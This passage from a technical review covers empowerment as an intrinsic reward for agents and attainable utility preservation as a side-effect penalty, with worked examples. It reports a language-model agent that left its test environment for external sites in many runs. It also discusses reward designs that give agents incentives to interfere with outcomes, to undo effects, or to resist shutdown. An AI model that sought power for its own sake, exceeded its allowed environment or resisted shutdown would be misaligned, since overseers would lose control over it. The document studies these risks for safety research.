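The method is most likely to fail where the agent has little experience. If the agent has rarely used a tool, the decoder cannot identify which actions led to which results, so the state of holding the tool gets a low score however useful the tool is. The final estimate is also not strictly a lower bound, because Mohamed and Rezende limit the entropy of the actions to stop the search from diverging, which changes the weight of the entropy term. They also fit the final score by regression, which can make it too high or too low.

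Later methods reduce some of these errors but have drawbacks. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) explains that many estimates were loose because their decoders ignored which set of skills (learned policies the agent can choose between) they were decoding. Skillset Empowerment trains the decoder to match each candidate set, but must evaluate many candidates. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses the information sent by a fully trained policy to estimate what the best policy could send. If training stops short of the best policy, this underestimates the state's empowerment.

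### From a score to behaviour

An agent needs a rule for using empowerment to choose its actions. The simplest is a greedy rule, under which the agent moves to whichever possible next state has the highest empowerment. It never performs the action sequences used to calculate those scores. For example, an agent in the middle of the room may have high empowerment because it could reach 61 cells, and then stay where it is.

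Greedy agents get stuck at local maxima. Suppose an agent's current position has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a position with 5 bits lies beyond a passage with 1 bit. A greedy agent stays where it is. If the empowerment of each state the agent enters is instead used as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent compares total rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. Staying gives 3/(1 − γ), and crossing gives 1 + 5γ/(1 − γ). Crossing is better whenever γ is above one half, and at γ = 0.9 it gives 46 against 30. Using empowerment as a reward can therefore make an agent accept a temporary loss of options to gain more later, as it might when fetching a distant resource.

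Mohamed and Rezende also mention rewarding the agent for the change in empowerment between one state and the next. If the reward is the discount factor γ times the new value, minus the old value, the terms cancel along any endless path. The discounted total is then minus the starting empowerment whatever the agent does, so the reward doesn't favor any policy. If the designer leaves out the γ, the total is (1 − γ) times what the agent would receive if it were rewarded for the level of empowerment, minus a constant. The agent then has the same preferences as one rewarded for the level, but the reward has less weight against a task reward.

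Another common reward is based on the actions the agent actually takes. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information under the agent's own policy. The reward for one step is log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s), where π is the policy and q the decoder. It is high when the agent takes an action that was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to infer from its result. On average it falls short of true empowerment, because the decoder may be wrong and the policy may not use the state's full capacity. Even in a state with high empowerment, the agent has to keep varying its actions to receive this reward.

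*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives an example with two states. The agent's action determines where it goes next in one state and has no influence in the other. Choosing evenly between the two actions in the controllable state would send 1 bit per step. The policy that sends the most information over time instead chooses to stay there two thirds of the time, which sends 0.92 bits but keeps the agent in control for longer.

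### Fixed sequences and feedback

The original definition is open-loop, meaning that it considers action sequences the agent fixes in advance and carries out without using new observations. Salge and colleagues expected that letting later actions respond to observations would make little difference in most settings. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) show in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* where the difference is large.

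In the paper's main example, a bridge three cells long connects a narrow corridor to open ground. Water lies on both sides, and an agent that falls in can no longer affect anything. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment uses fixed action sequences, which cannot correct for a gust. Many of them end in the water, so open-loop empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge, and a greedy agent would never cross. The paper's alternative, process empowerment, uses policies that can react to each observation. It rises steadily along the bridge, because an agent that corrects its course usually gets across.

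Without noise, the two scores are identical because the actions determine everything the agent will see. As noise increases, both scores fall and the gap between them widens. Open-loop empowerment therefore tends to undervalue positions whose options lie behind a risky passage, even when a careful agent could get through.

Process empowerment can be positive even when an agent has no influence, a flaw that Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how much the final observation depends on the actions and the intermediate observations together. If an agent with no influence watches a coin land and then lie still, its first observation of the coin predicts its second, so its two-step process empowerment is 1 bit. The alternative formula avoids this flaw but has no equally convenient algorithm yet. The feedback version also takes more computation because it searches over policies, not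 just action sequences.

An older way to allow feedback uses directed information. This sums, over all steps, how much information the actions so far give about the newest observation beyond what earlier observations gave. It correctly gives the agent watching the coin a score of zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies this measure to the whole path rather than only its end, so the maximum is n log₂ |𝒜| bits for n steps with |𝒜| available actions. On open floor, five steps with five actions reach the maximum of 11.6 bits, almost twice the 5.93 bits under the original definition, because different routes to the same cell now count separately. Scores from different versions of empowerment are therefore not comparable.

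### Control, variety and being influenced

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains empowerment as a preference for variety under a constraint. The agent seeks many possible outcomes, but only counts variety that it controls. A rival called the maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for varied actions and varied states. It also rewards the entropy that remains in the next state after the agent has chosen its action, if the designer gives that term a positive weight, whereas empowerment subtracts this entropy. With that positive weight, a room where every action leads to a random cell is attractive under maximum occupancy, but its empowerment is zero bits.

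Such a room still gives the agent something to react to. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of information measure in the opposite direction to define an agent's plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that its plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. This also holds when the environment is another agent. In their example of two people playing poker, a player with more chips can place more different bets, so this resource increases the player's empowerment and gives the opponent more to respond to.

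Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the period and the numbers of possible actions and observations. An agent that reached this limit through empowerment alone would not respond to anything it observed in that period. The result concerns the information that a particular agent actually exchanges with its environment, so it does not imply that every state with high capacity makes an agent unresponsive. The agent could, for instance, alternate between periods of control and periods of learning.

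### What the designer has to choose

Empowerment needs no reward function, but it needs a set of sensors. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that has a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, every cell has the same empowerment. If the box is too heavy to push, it blocks the agent's way and lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent can see it.

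*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment over observations cannot exceed empowerment over the underlying states, and that the two are equal only if the sensors keep the relevant reachable states distinct. A designer can deliberately leave out parts of the state, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does with a matrix that selects which parts count. If the matrix includes the agent's bank balance, every balance the agent could bring about is a separate outcome, but if it includes only the agent's position, money counts only through the places it helps the agent reach.

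The action set affects empowerment in a similar way. Adding a button that duplicates another changes nothing, but adding one with a new effect raises empowerment wherever it works. Abel and colleagues extend this to the agent's own limits. The maximum can be taken over all conceivable ways of acting, or only over those that the agent's body, memory and computing budget allow. Restricting the set can never increase empowerment.

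With a horizon of n steps, a box more than n steps away has no effect on the score. If the horizon is a single step, an agent in the middle of a tiny locked room scores the same as one on an open field. With a very long horizon, the differences between positions disappear. In a ten-by-ten grid whose cells are all connected, an agent with 100 steps can reach any cell from any other, so all positions score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to move. A sensor that records every past action also makes all positions score the same, because every sequence of actions then has a distinct result. Some of the strongest objections to empowerment as a measure of resources concern the choice of horizon and how the designer encodes the actions.

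In continuous worlds, the designer must also decide how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. Two pushes of slightly different strength never lead to exactly the same position, so without noise every action has its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise, which makes nearby outcomes hard to tell apart. More noise leaves fewer distinguishable outcomes, so the scale of the score depends partly on the noise level the designer chooses.

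Calculating empowerment also requires transition probabilities. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes. An agent that mistakenly believes a disconnected lever works has subjective empowerment of 1 bit and objective empowerment of zero. The same paper reserves the term "true empowerment" for what an agent can actually do once it has an objective, since it will then not use every way of acting open to it.

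Ignorance can lower the subjective score as well. Suppose two rooms have reliable levers, but the red and green levers are swapped in one of them. An agent that does not know which room it is in expects each lamp to light half the time, whichever lever it pulls, so its subjective one-step empowerment is zero. Finding out which room it is in raises this to 1 bit, although the levers have not changed. The agent would gain reward by finding out if the reward were based on subjective empowerment, but not if it were based on objective empowerment, because both rooms already score 1 bit.

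## What agents rewarded for their own empowerment do

Agents that maximise their own empowerment pick up objects and open up new areas when this increases the number of outcomes that their score counts. Other agents with the same reward stay where they are or destroy material in their way. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds with little to hoard, so we know more about whether such agents acquire things than about when they would stop.

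Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced empowerment in 2005, wanted to explain how animals survive when a single wrong action can kill them. A species can learn only so much from its members' deaths, so they suggested that a general drive might guide each animal while it is alive. They hoped this drive would unify several narrower measures of success: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and reach more places to reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. Unlike sugar and money, status can't be collected, because it is a rank and one chimpanzee's gain is usually another's loss.

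Salge and colleagues made a similar point in their 2013 introduction: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay alive without a separate penalty for dying. However, a healthy agent whose actions have no effect also has zero empowerment, so death and paralysis get the same score.

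A broad definition of resource gathering covers anything an agent does to raise its empowerment, even walking to the middle of a room. It is more informative to ask whether the agent acquires something new, protects something it has, or just changes its position.

### Mazes, boxes and crowds

In the ten-by-ten maze used to introduce empowerment, an agent could only move. Cells with high five-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the other cells, so an agent seeking higher empowerment would move to a central cell without gathering any resources.

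In the early box world, empowerment scores rose as the agent got closer to a box that it could both push and see. Mohamed and Rezende later found the same pattern with agents that saw the world as an image. When they placed four movable boxes in a row, the scores were highest around the boxes. An agent next to a box has access to a tool but doesn't possess it, because it loses the advantage by walking away. These results are maps of the scores at each position, so they show where an agent would prefer to be but don't record what an agent did.

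Other agents can affect an agent's empowerment, as a box can. In simulations by Capdepuy and co-workers, described by Salge and colleagues, each agent sensed only how many other agents were nearby in each direction. An agent had nothing to sense in empty space and no room to move in a dense crowd, and agents evolved for high empowerment formed structures between these extremes. Capdepuy also found settings in which one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others in which selfish agents all achieved high empowerment.

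### Keys, bricks and a predator

Mohamed and Rezende's task with a key and a door is a clearer case of acquisition. The door separates two rooms, and an agent that collects the key can open it. The agent gets no external reward and follows the greedy rule, with a horizon of five steps. Empowerment is highest around the key until the agent collects it, and then highest near the door.

Opening the door may not be the only reason the agent is drawn to the key. The agent observes an image, so standing in a cell with the key gone is a different outcome from standing there with the key still on the floor. A key that opened nothing would therefore also raise the scores around it. Repeating the task with a useless key would separate the value of access from the value of making a visible change.

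In two other tasks, the agent can lay bricks while lava spreads towards it. It walls off the entrance to a corridor in the first task, a maze that the lava would eventually fill, and builds a similar barrier in the second, which has only a single corridor. In both, it uses material to keep some of the space it already had. In a further task, a predator chases the agent around a simulated surface and, on catching it, sends it to a random place. By learning to keep away, the agent preserves its control over where it ends up but acquires nothing.

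### Rebuilding a block world

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let an agent rebuild its surroundings in a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. The standard agent can carry one block at a time and has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, do nothing, or destroy the block it is carrying.

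Before each turn, the agent considers every state it could enter next. From each, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in an exact model of the world and counts the different locations where they end. It then takes the action that leads to the state with the highest count. Only the agent's location counts, so carrying a block has no value in itself.

Salge and colleagues put three kinds of agent in a space of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth filling the lowest five layers, and let each act for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down first, then used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run, its score rose until about turn 700. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging. A flying agent dug down through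 the middle and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way.

All three agents had the same reward and the same supply of earth blocks. The climber collected blocks and built staircases with them to reach more places, whereas the flyer got rid of them. Whether blocks were a resource therefore depended on what the agent's body could do with them. Unlike a good position in a maze, the staircases remained in the world after the climber built them, so a second climbing agent could have used them.

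In another experiment, a stream of lava divided a small world in two, and the agent started in the smaller part. It usually picked up a block one step away from the lava, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed. Nearly all agents did this straight away. The agent compared only the scores of the states one action ahead, so it didn't plan the bridge in advance. Holding a block increased the number of locations it could reach, since it could use the block to cross, and placing the block increased that number again. The agent acquired the block to reach more locations, even though no task required it to cross.

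In the last experiment, lava spread across the surface every five turns. Agents most often placed a block at lava level and stood on it, and some then stayed on that one-block island and did nothing more. Others dug a shelter, covered the entrance and excavated tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials. The islands and dams preserved part of what the agents had, while the tunnels let agents regain much of the mobility they had lost.

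An agent that uses this sampling method is likely to overlook resources that random sequences rarely reach, such as a tool that is useful only after a long, exact series of steps. If a random sequence reaches a location with probability p, the chance that at least one of 1,000 sequences reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 63% if one sequence in 1,000 reaches the location, but under 10% if one in 10,000 does.

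### What one more resource is worth

The block-world agent had no reason to stockpile blocks for their own sake, partly because the researchers counted only locations and partly because empowerment has more general limits on what counts as a gain. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) say it quantifies the options "available and visible to the organism".

A resource adds nothing to an agent's empowerment if the agent cannot sense its effects. In the 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect, this control does not count towards the patient's empowerment. But an animal in the dark gains empowerment from being able to produce a flash it can see, whether or not the flash is useful.

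The same paper shows how a sensor can limit the value of new abilities. Klyubin and colleagues evolved an agent's set of moves to maximise its four-step empowerment. Its sensor had 16 states, which roughly indicated the direction of a signal source, so its empowerment could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The agent could have up to ten moves, but near the source four were enough to reach this limit, so a fifth would have added nothing. Further away, the agent could not reach every direction in time, and with a small penalty for each move, evolution kept only two or three.

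The horizon has a similar effect. A greedy agent that looks 15 steps ahead assigns no value to a shop 20 steps away or to the money it could spend there. An agent that maximises its total empowerment over time may still go to the shop.

A duplicate tool adds no empowerment if the original never fails and the agent's sensors don't register how many copies it has. Spares increase empowerment when tools can fail. Suppose a corkscrew breaks one time in ten before the bottle is open. An agent that can either try to open the bottle or leave it shut then has an empowerment of 0.76 bits. A spare that fails independently raises this to 0.96 bits, and a second spare raises it to 0.99. Most of the worlds above are deterministic, so a tendency to hoard spares could not have shown up in them.

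Each further bit of empowerment requires twice as many possible outcomes, but not always twice as many resources. Suppose an agent in a shop can buy one item or nothing, and each coin adds one item to those it can afford. With k coins, it has k + 1 possible outcomes. Now suppose the agent collects remote controls, each of which switches a different lamp. Any combination of lamps can be on, so each new control doubles the number of possible patterns until the agent has more controls than it has time to press. The table assumes that the agent can press one control or do nothing at each of five steps.

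| Number held | Empowerment from coins | Empowerment from remote controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 5 | 2.58 bits | 5.00 bits |
| 10 | 3.46 bits | 9.32 bits |
| 20 | 4.39 bits | 14.41 bits |

The empowerment gained from each extra coin falls quickly, while each of the first five controls adds a full bit and each of the next five adds almost as much. The logarithm therefore does little to discourage an agent from gathering resources it can combine.

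Diminishing returns also don't stop an agent from gathering unless gathering has a downside. The 21st coin still adds 0.07 bits of empowerment, so an agent with no other reward and no better way to raise its empowerment would pick it up. It would stop only once it could reach every outcome its sensors can distinguish, which Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

Knowledge can be a resource too. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. A child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use a stick to fetch a toy. The block-world agent already had an exact model of its world, so that experiment could not show whether the agent would have sought information.

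### Empowerment alongside a task

Designers usually want an agent to do something besides maximising its options. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use empowerment to make simulated robots less likely to crash. In place of ordinary empowerment, which needs some noise to be useful in a continuous world, they use the logarithm of the volume the robot could reach within a short time without a collision. They then multiply the task reward by this term:

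reward = task reward × log(c × reachable volume).

The constant c controls how cautious the robot is. The reward is positive only if the reachable volume exceeds 1/c, which is 0.1 when c = 10 and 2 when c = 0.5. The suggested horizon is the time the robot needs to stop from full speed. With a much longer horizon, every simulated path might end in a collision, and with a much shorter one, the volume would indicate little about danger.

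A ball trained on the task reward alone took the short, narrow route through a maze and collided more often than one trained with the empowerment term, which took the longer, wide route. Daubt and Redder also tested drones on 100 layouts. The drone succeeded on 82% of them without the term, compared with 89% at c = 10, 92% at c = 1 and 99% at c = 0.5. At the most cautious setting, the drone took an average of 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle, instead of 6.6.

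These agents kept room to manoeuvre, but there was nothing for them to acquire. How the designer combines the task reward with empowerment may matter as much as the empowerment measure itself. Here the task reward, e⁻ᵈ at distance d from the target, is multiplied by empowerment. The task reward is 0.37 at one unit and 0.05 at three, so empowerment would have to be more than seven times as large at three units for the two positions to be worth the same. If the designer added empowerment instead, open space would earn the same bonus at any distance from the target, and a large enough bonus could draw the agent away from its task.

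### Power as an end in itself

An ordinary reward maximiser seeks power only if power helps it earn reward, but an agent rewarded for empowerment is rewarded for control itself. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent that maximises only external reward might be indifferent between them, while an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the one with more control.

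This follows almost directly from the definition, but Hayashi and Takahashi also make a bolder claim, that an ideal reward maximiser ends up maximising empowerment as well. Their argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions. They define its variational empowerment, an estimate of its true empowerment, as

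variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between its predicted policy and the optimal policy.

As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions converge to the optimal policy and its variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that as the agent improves, it naturally moves towards states where it has more control.

The gap between empowerment and variational empowerment can shrink while the agent stays in the same state with the same options. For example, if a state's empowerment is 1 bit and its variational empowerment is 0.7 bits, learning can close the gap by raising the variational empowerment to 1 bit. For the agent to gather resources, the empowerment itself would have to rise above 1 bit, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. The argument is also purely theoretical, and assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that can calculate empowerment efficiently.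 It supports the claim that an empowerment reward makes power an end in itself, but not the claim that every ideal reward maximiser behaves as if it had such a reward.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Language-model agents can find passwords, use tools and enter restricted parts of a website, so they have more to acquire than agents in grid worlds. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the empowerment of such agents but did not reward them for it. Their results show which actions increase estimated empowerment, but not what an agent trained to maximise it would do.

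Song and colleagues' measure, effective empowerment, is a form of on-policy empowerment that relates an agent's action to a randomly chosen later state, so administrator access may not raise it if the agent never uses that access. To estimate it from text, they train networks to recognise which later observation followed a given moment, once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together. The estimate is higher when knowing the action improves recognition more.

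They first checked the method in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. They could calculate the true scores in both, and the rank correlation between estimated and true scores for individual states was between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents in the grid scored lowest when immovable boxes shut them in, higher when they had a way out, and highest when they could move the boxes. Actions that led to a new state scored higher than invalid ones, such as walking into a box.

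The test closest to resource gathering used a simulated shopping site. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in before it could use the administrator panel. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid details. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. Most of the difference came from the password. Valid passwords scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, while the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant. This makes sense because a correct username gives no access without the right password.

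The agent needed the access it gained for its assigned tasks, and the prompt for the web tasks gave the address of a page with login details. The experiment therefore shows that estimated empowerment can be used to detect when an agent gains access, but it gives no evidence that the agent sought access for its own sake. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

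Two further results show that high empowerment scores can have very different causes. On tasks set in a copy of the website Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B did poorly but had fairly high estimated empowerment. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test environment and visited external sites, often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as artificial inflation, since the visits did not help with the task and seem to have come from confusion. But the score was arguably a correct sign of resource gathering, because the agent reached places outside its intended limits. In a customer-service test, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment than larger ones because they made many kinds of invalid tool call and received many different error messages. Their actions had varied and predictable effects, but the models gained no access to anything.

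## How the attainable utility penalty is defined and computed

Turner and colleagues designed attainable utility preservation to stop agents from breaking things, so its equations contain no term for money, tools or access. Whether it discourages resource gathering depends on how the equations treat changes in what the agent is able to do.

Forbidding all irreversible actions would protect the vase in the box-carrying robot's path, but it would also rule out tasks that require such actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that an agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The agent should break the eggs because the task requires it, and walk around the vase because doing so takes little extra time. Subtracting a penalty from the reward can produce both choices if the penalty is smaller than the reward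 for the omelette but larger than the value of the time saved by hitting the vase.

Turner and colleagues measure damage by its effect on other goals because they picture reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the function. If a robot goes to the wrong place, it spoils only one round, but if it wrecks a machine, it also spoils every later round in which the designers need that machine.

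### The three equations

The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ be the Q-value under the i-th of them, ∅ the no-op, R the task reward and λ the weight of the penalty. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The agent never pursues the auxiliary functions. It only uses them to calculate what it could achieve after each action.

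Suppose a robot faces a vase, and its goal is the cell just behind the vase. Walking through the vase takes two moves and going around takes four. One auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for putting a flower in the vase, which the robot could do on its next move. The other gives a reward of 1 for reaching a window, which is three moves away by either route. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the k-th move is worth 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. If the robot does nothing for one step, it can place the flower on the second move and reach the window on the fourth, so the Q-values are 0.9 and 0.729.

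| Next move | Q-value, flower | Q-value, window | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Deduction at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.981 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Step to the side | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.171 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The penalty for walking through the vase is |0 − 0.9| + |0.81 − 0.729| = 0.981, and the scale is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. Going around delays a task reward of 1 from the second move to the fourth, which lowers its discounted value by 0.17, but it reduces the deduction by 0.33. The robot therefore goes around if we count only the penalty for the first move.

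Both moves bring the window closer than waiting would, and the absolute value makes this gain count as much as an equal loss, so the robot loses some reward just for moving. With the default discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use, the deduction for stepping aside falls to 0.003, while the deduction for breaking the vase is still 0.34. When the discount factor is this close to 1, the deduction depends little on where the robot is standing and mainly on changes it cannot undo.

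Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If both functions gave rewards of 10 instead of 1, the penalty and the scale would each be ten times as large. The deduction still depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step, forever, would not change what the robot could do, but it would add 10 to each Q-value at γ = 0.9. The deduction for breaking the vase would then fall from 0.40 to 0.03. Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which removes the dependence on the zero point.

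The ratio also treats large gains and large losses differently. If auxiliary rewards are never negative, losses alone can raise the ratio to at most 1, which happens when the agent loses every ability. Gains have no such limit, so an action that triples every auxiliary Q-value has a ratio of 2.

### Learning the penalty

The agent can learn all the Q-values from experience. After each move from state s to state s′, it makes the same update for every auxiliary function and for the AUP reward itself:

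Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The bracketed term is the gap between the current estimate and the one implied by the latest move, and α is the fraction of that gap the agent closes. With 30 auxiliary functions, the agent updates 31 tables after each move.

The AUP reward changes during training because it depends on auxiliary Q-values that the agent is still learning. Turner and colleagues prove that it converges if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under these conditions the auxiliary Q-values converge, so the penalty and the scale do too, and then so does the agent's Q-value for the AUP reward.

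In the AUP grid worlds, each auxiliary function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best policy for another 2,000. Reaching the goal earned 1, and a score hidden from the agent deducted 2 for a side effect. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, and in another world bumped into a person. The AUP learner reached the goal in both worlds without causing these side effects. In the crate world, five random functions were enough, though none was designed to involve crates.

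The penalty weight λ has an upper limit in these experiments. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and it can pursue nothing afterward, so every auxiliary Q-value is zero. The penalty then equals the scale, their ratio is 1, and the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at λ = 0.67 and −0.2 at λ = 1.2. Doing nothing forever gives zero reward, so at λ = 1.2 the agent never finishes the task. Although reaching the goal cell damages nothing, the penalty counts it as a total loss of ability, only because the model ends the agent's future along with the task.

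### Three baselines

The equations compare each action with a no-op at that moment. Designers could instead compare the current state with the starting state, or with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.

A starting-state baseline penalises change the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer attain any goal that involves the dish, so the penalty gives it a reason to knock the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Agents with an attainable-utility penalty and this baseline interfered, whereas an agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone.

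The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It removes this incentive because the customer eats in that world too, but it creates a different one. In another of their tests, a vase on a belt will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for removing it. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty for this deviation is 2 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid up to 30 in penalties by putting the vase back. It has already collected the reward, so it puts the vase back, a behavior called offsetting.

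Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with skipping only that action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has nothing to gain by putting it back.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Dish on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Agent takes it from the customer | Agent rescues it |
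| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it |

The stepwise baseline works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is driving a car and concludes that taking its hands off the wheel would be the least disruptive option. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so an agent could spill coffee in the car without a penalty because the crash would have ruined the car anyway.

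Some environments have no no-op. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that must keep choosing branches of a tree and gives up options with every choice. He suggested that in small worlds the default policy could be the one that maximises power over many goals. In the crate world, that policy would go around the crate. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that in the real world it would accumulate useful resources, and Turner agreed that nobody should use it there. With that default, the penalty would apply to an agent that declined to gather resources.

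### Delayed effects

Comparing single actions misses delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will destroy it a few steps later. The auxiliary Q-values hardly change, because an agent that cared about the vase could take it off on the next move. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, so the penalty doesn't count the damage.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and doing nothing from the start. It then compares the auxiliary values at the end of the two simulations. The vase breaks in only one simulation, so the penalty applies when the agent puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues simulated up to time step nine. Their version without a model could not do this, so it failed the off-switch test.

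A comparison at a single time still misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout, with less weight on later steps:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where Vₖ is the value after k steps of doing nothing. Suppose this value is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, and γ = 0.9. If the vase breaks after two steps, the rollout value is 0.19 instead of 1. If it breaks after twelve, a check at step nine finds no difference, while the weighted average still falls by 0.28.

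Rollouts also have a problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an example. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty. With an absolute penalty, the agent would even lose a little more reward for closing the door, because that raises its attainable utilities above the new default.

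Undoing an effect is therefore only sometimes desirable. The agent should close the door, but it should not put the rescued vase back on the belt or, in Filan's example, cure cancer and then kill as many people as cancer would have killed. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. In the belt example, this means rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, rather than once for moving it.

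Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Such a reward also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since the agent keeps receiving it after the task is done. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. They also criticise the rollouts for assuming that the agent can take no further action, so that an agent considering a jump, for example, cannot include its landing in the plan.

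### Relative reachability and the wider family

AUP belongs to a family that Krakovna and colleagues, in their earlier paper, call value-difference measures. Each compares the current state s with a baseline state s′ through a weighted sum:

d(s, s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

The designer chooses the sources of value x, their weights wₓ and a function f that turns each difference into a penalty. In attainable utility, each x is a reward function and f takes the absolute value. In relative reachability, each x is a state, and Vₓ(s) is γ to the power of the number of steps needed to get from s to x, or zero if the agent cannot get there. Its f counts only losses, so relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state. Attainable utility can reproduce this penalty if it uses one reward function per state, each giving a reward of 1 on arrival, if it also ignores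 gains, and if the agent can visit each state only once.

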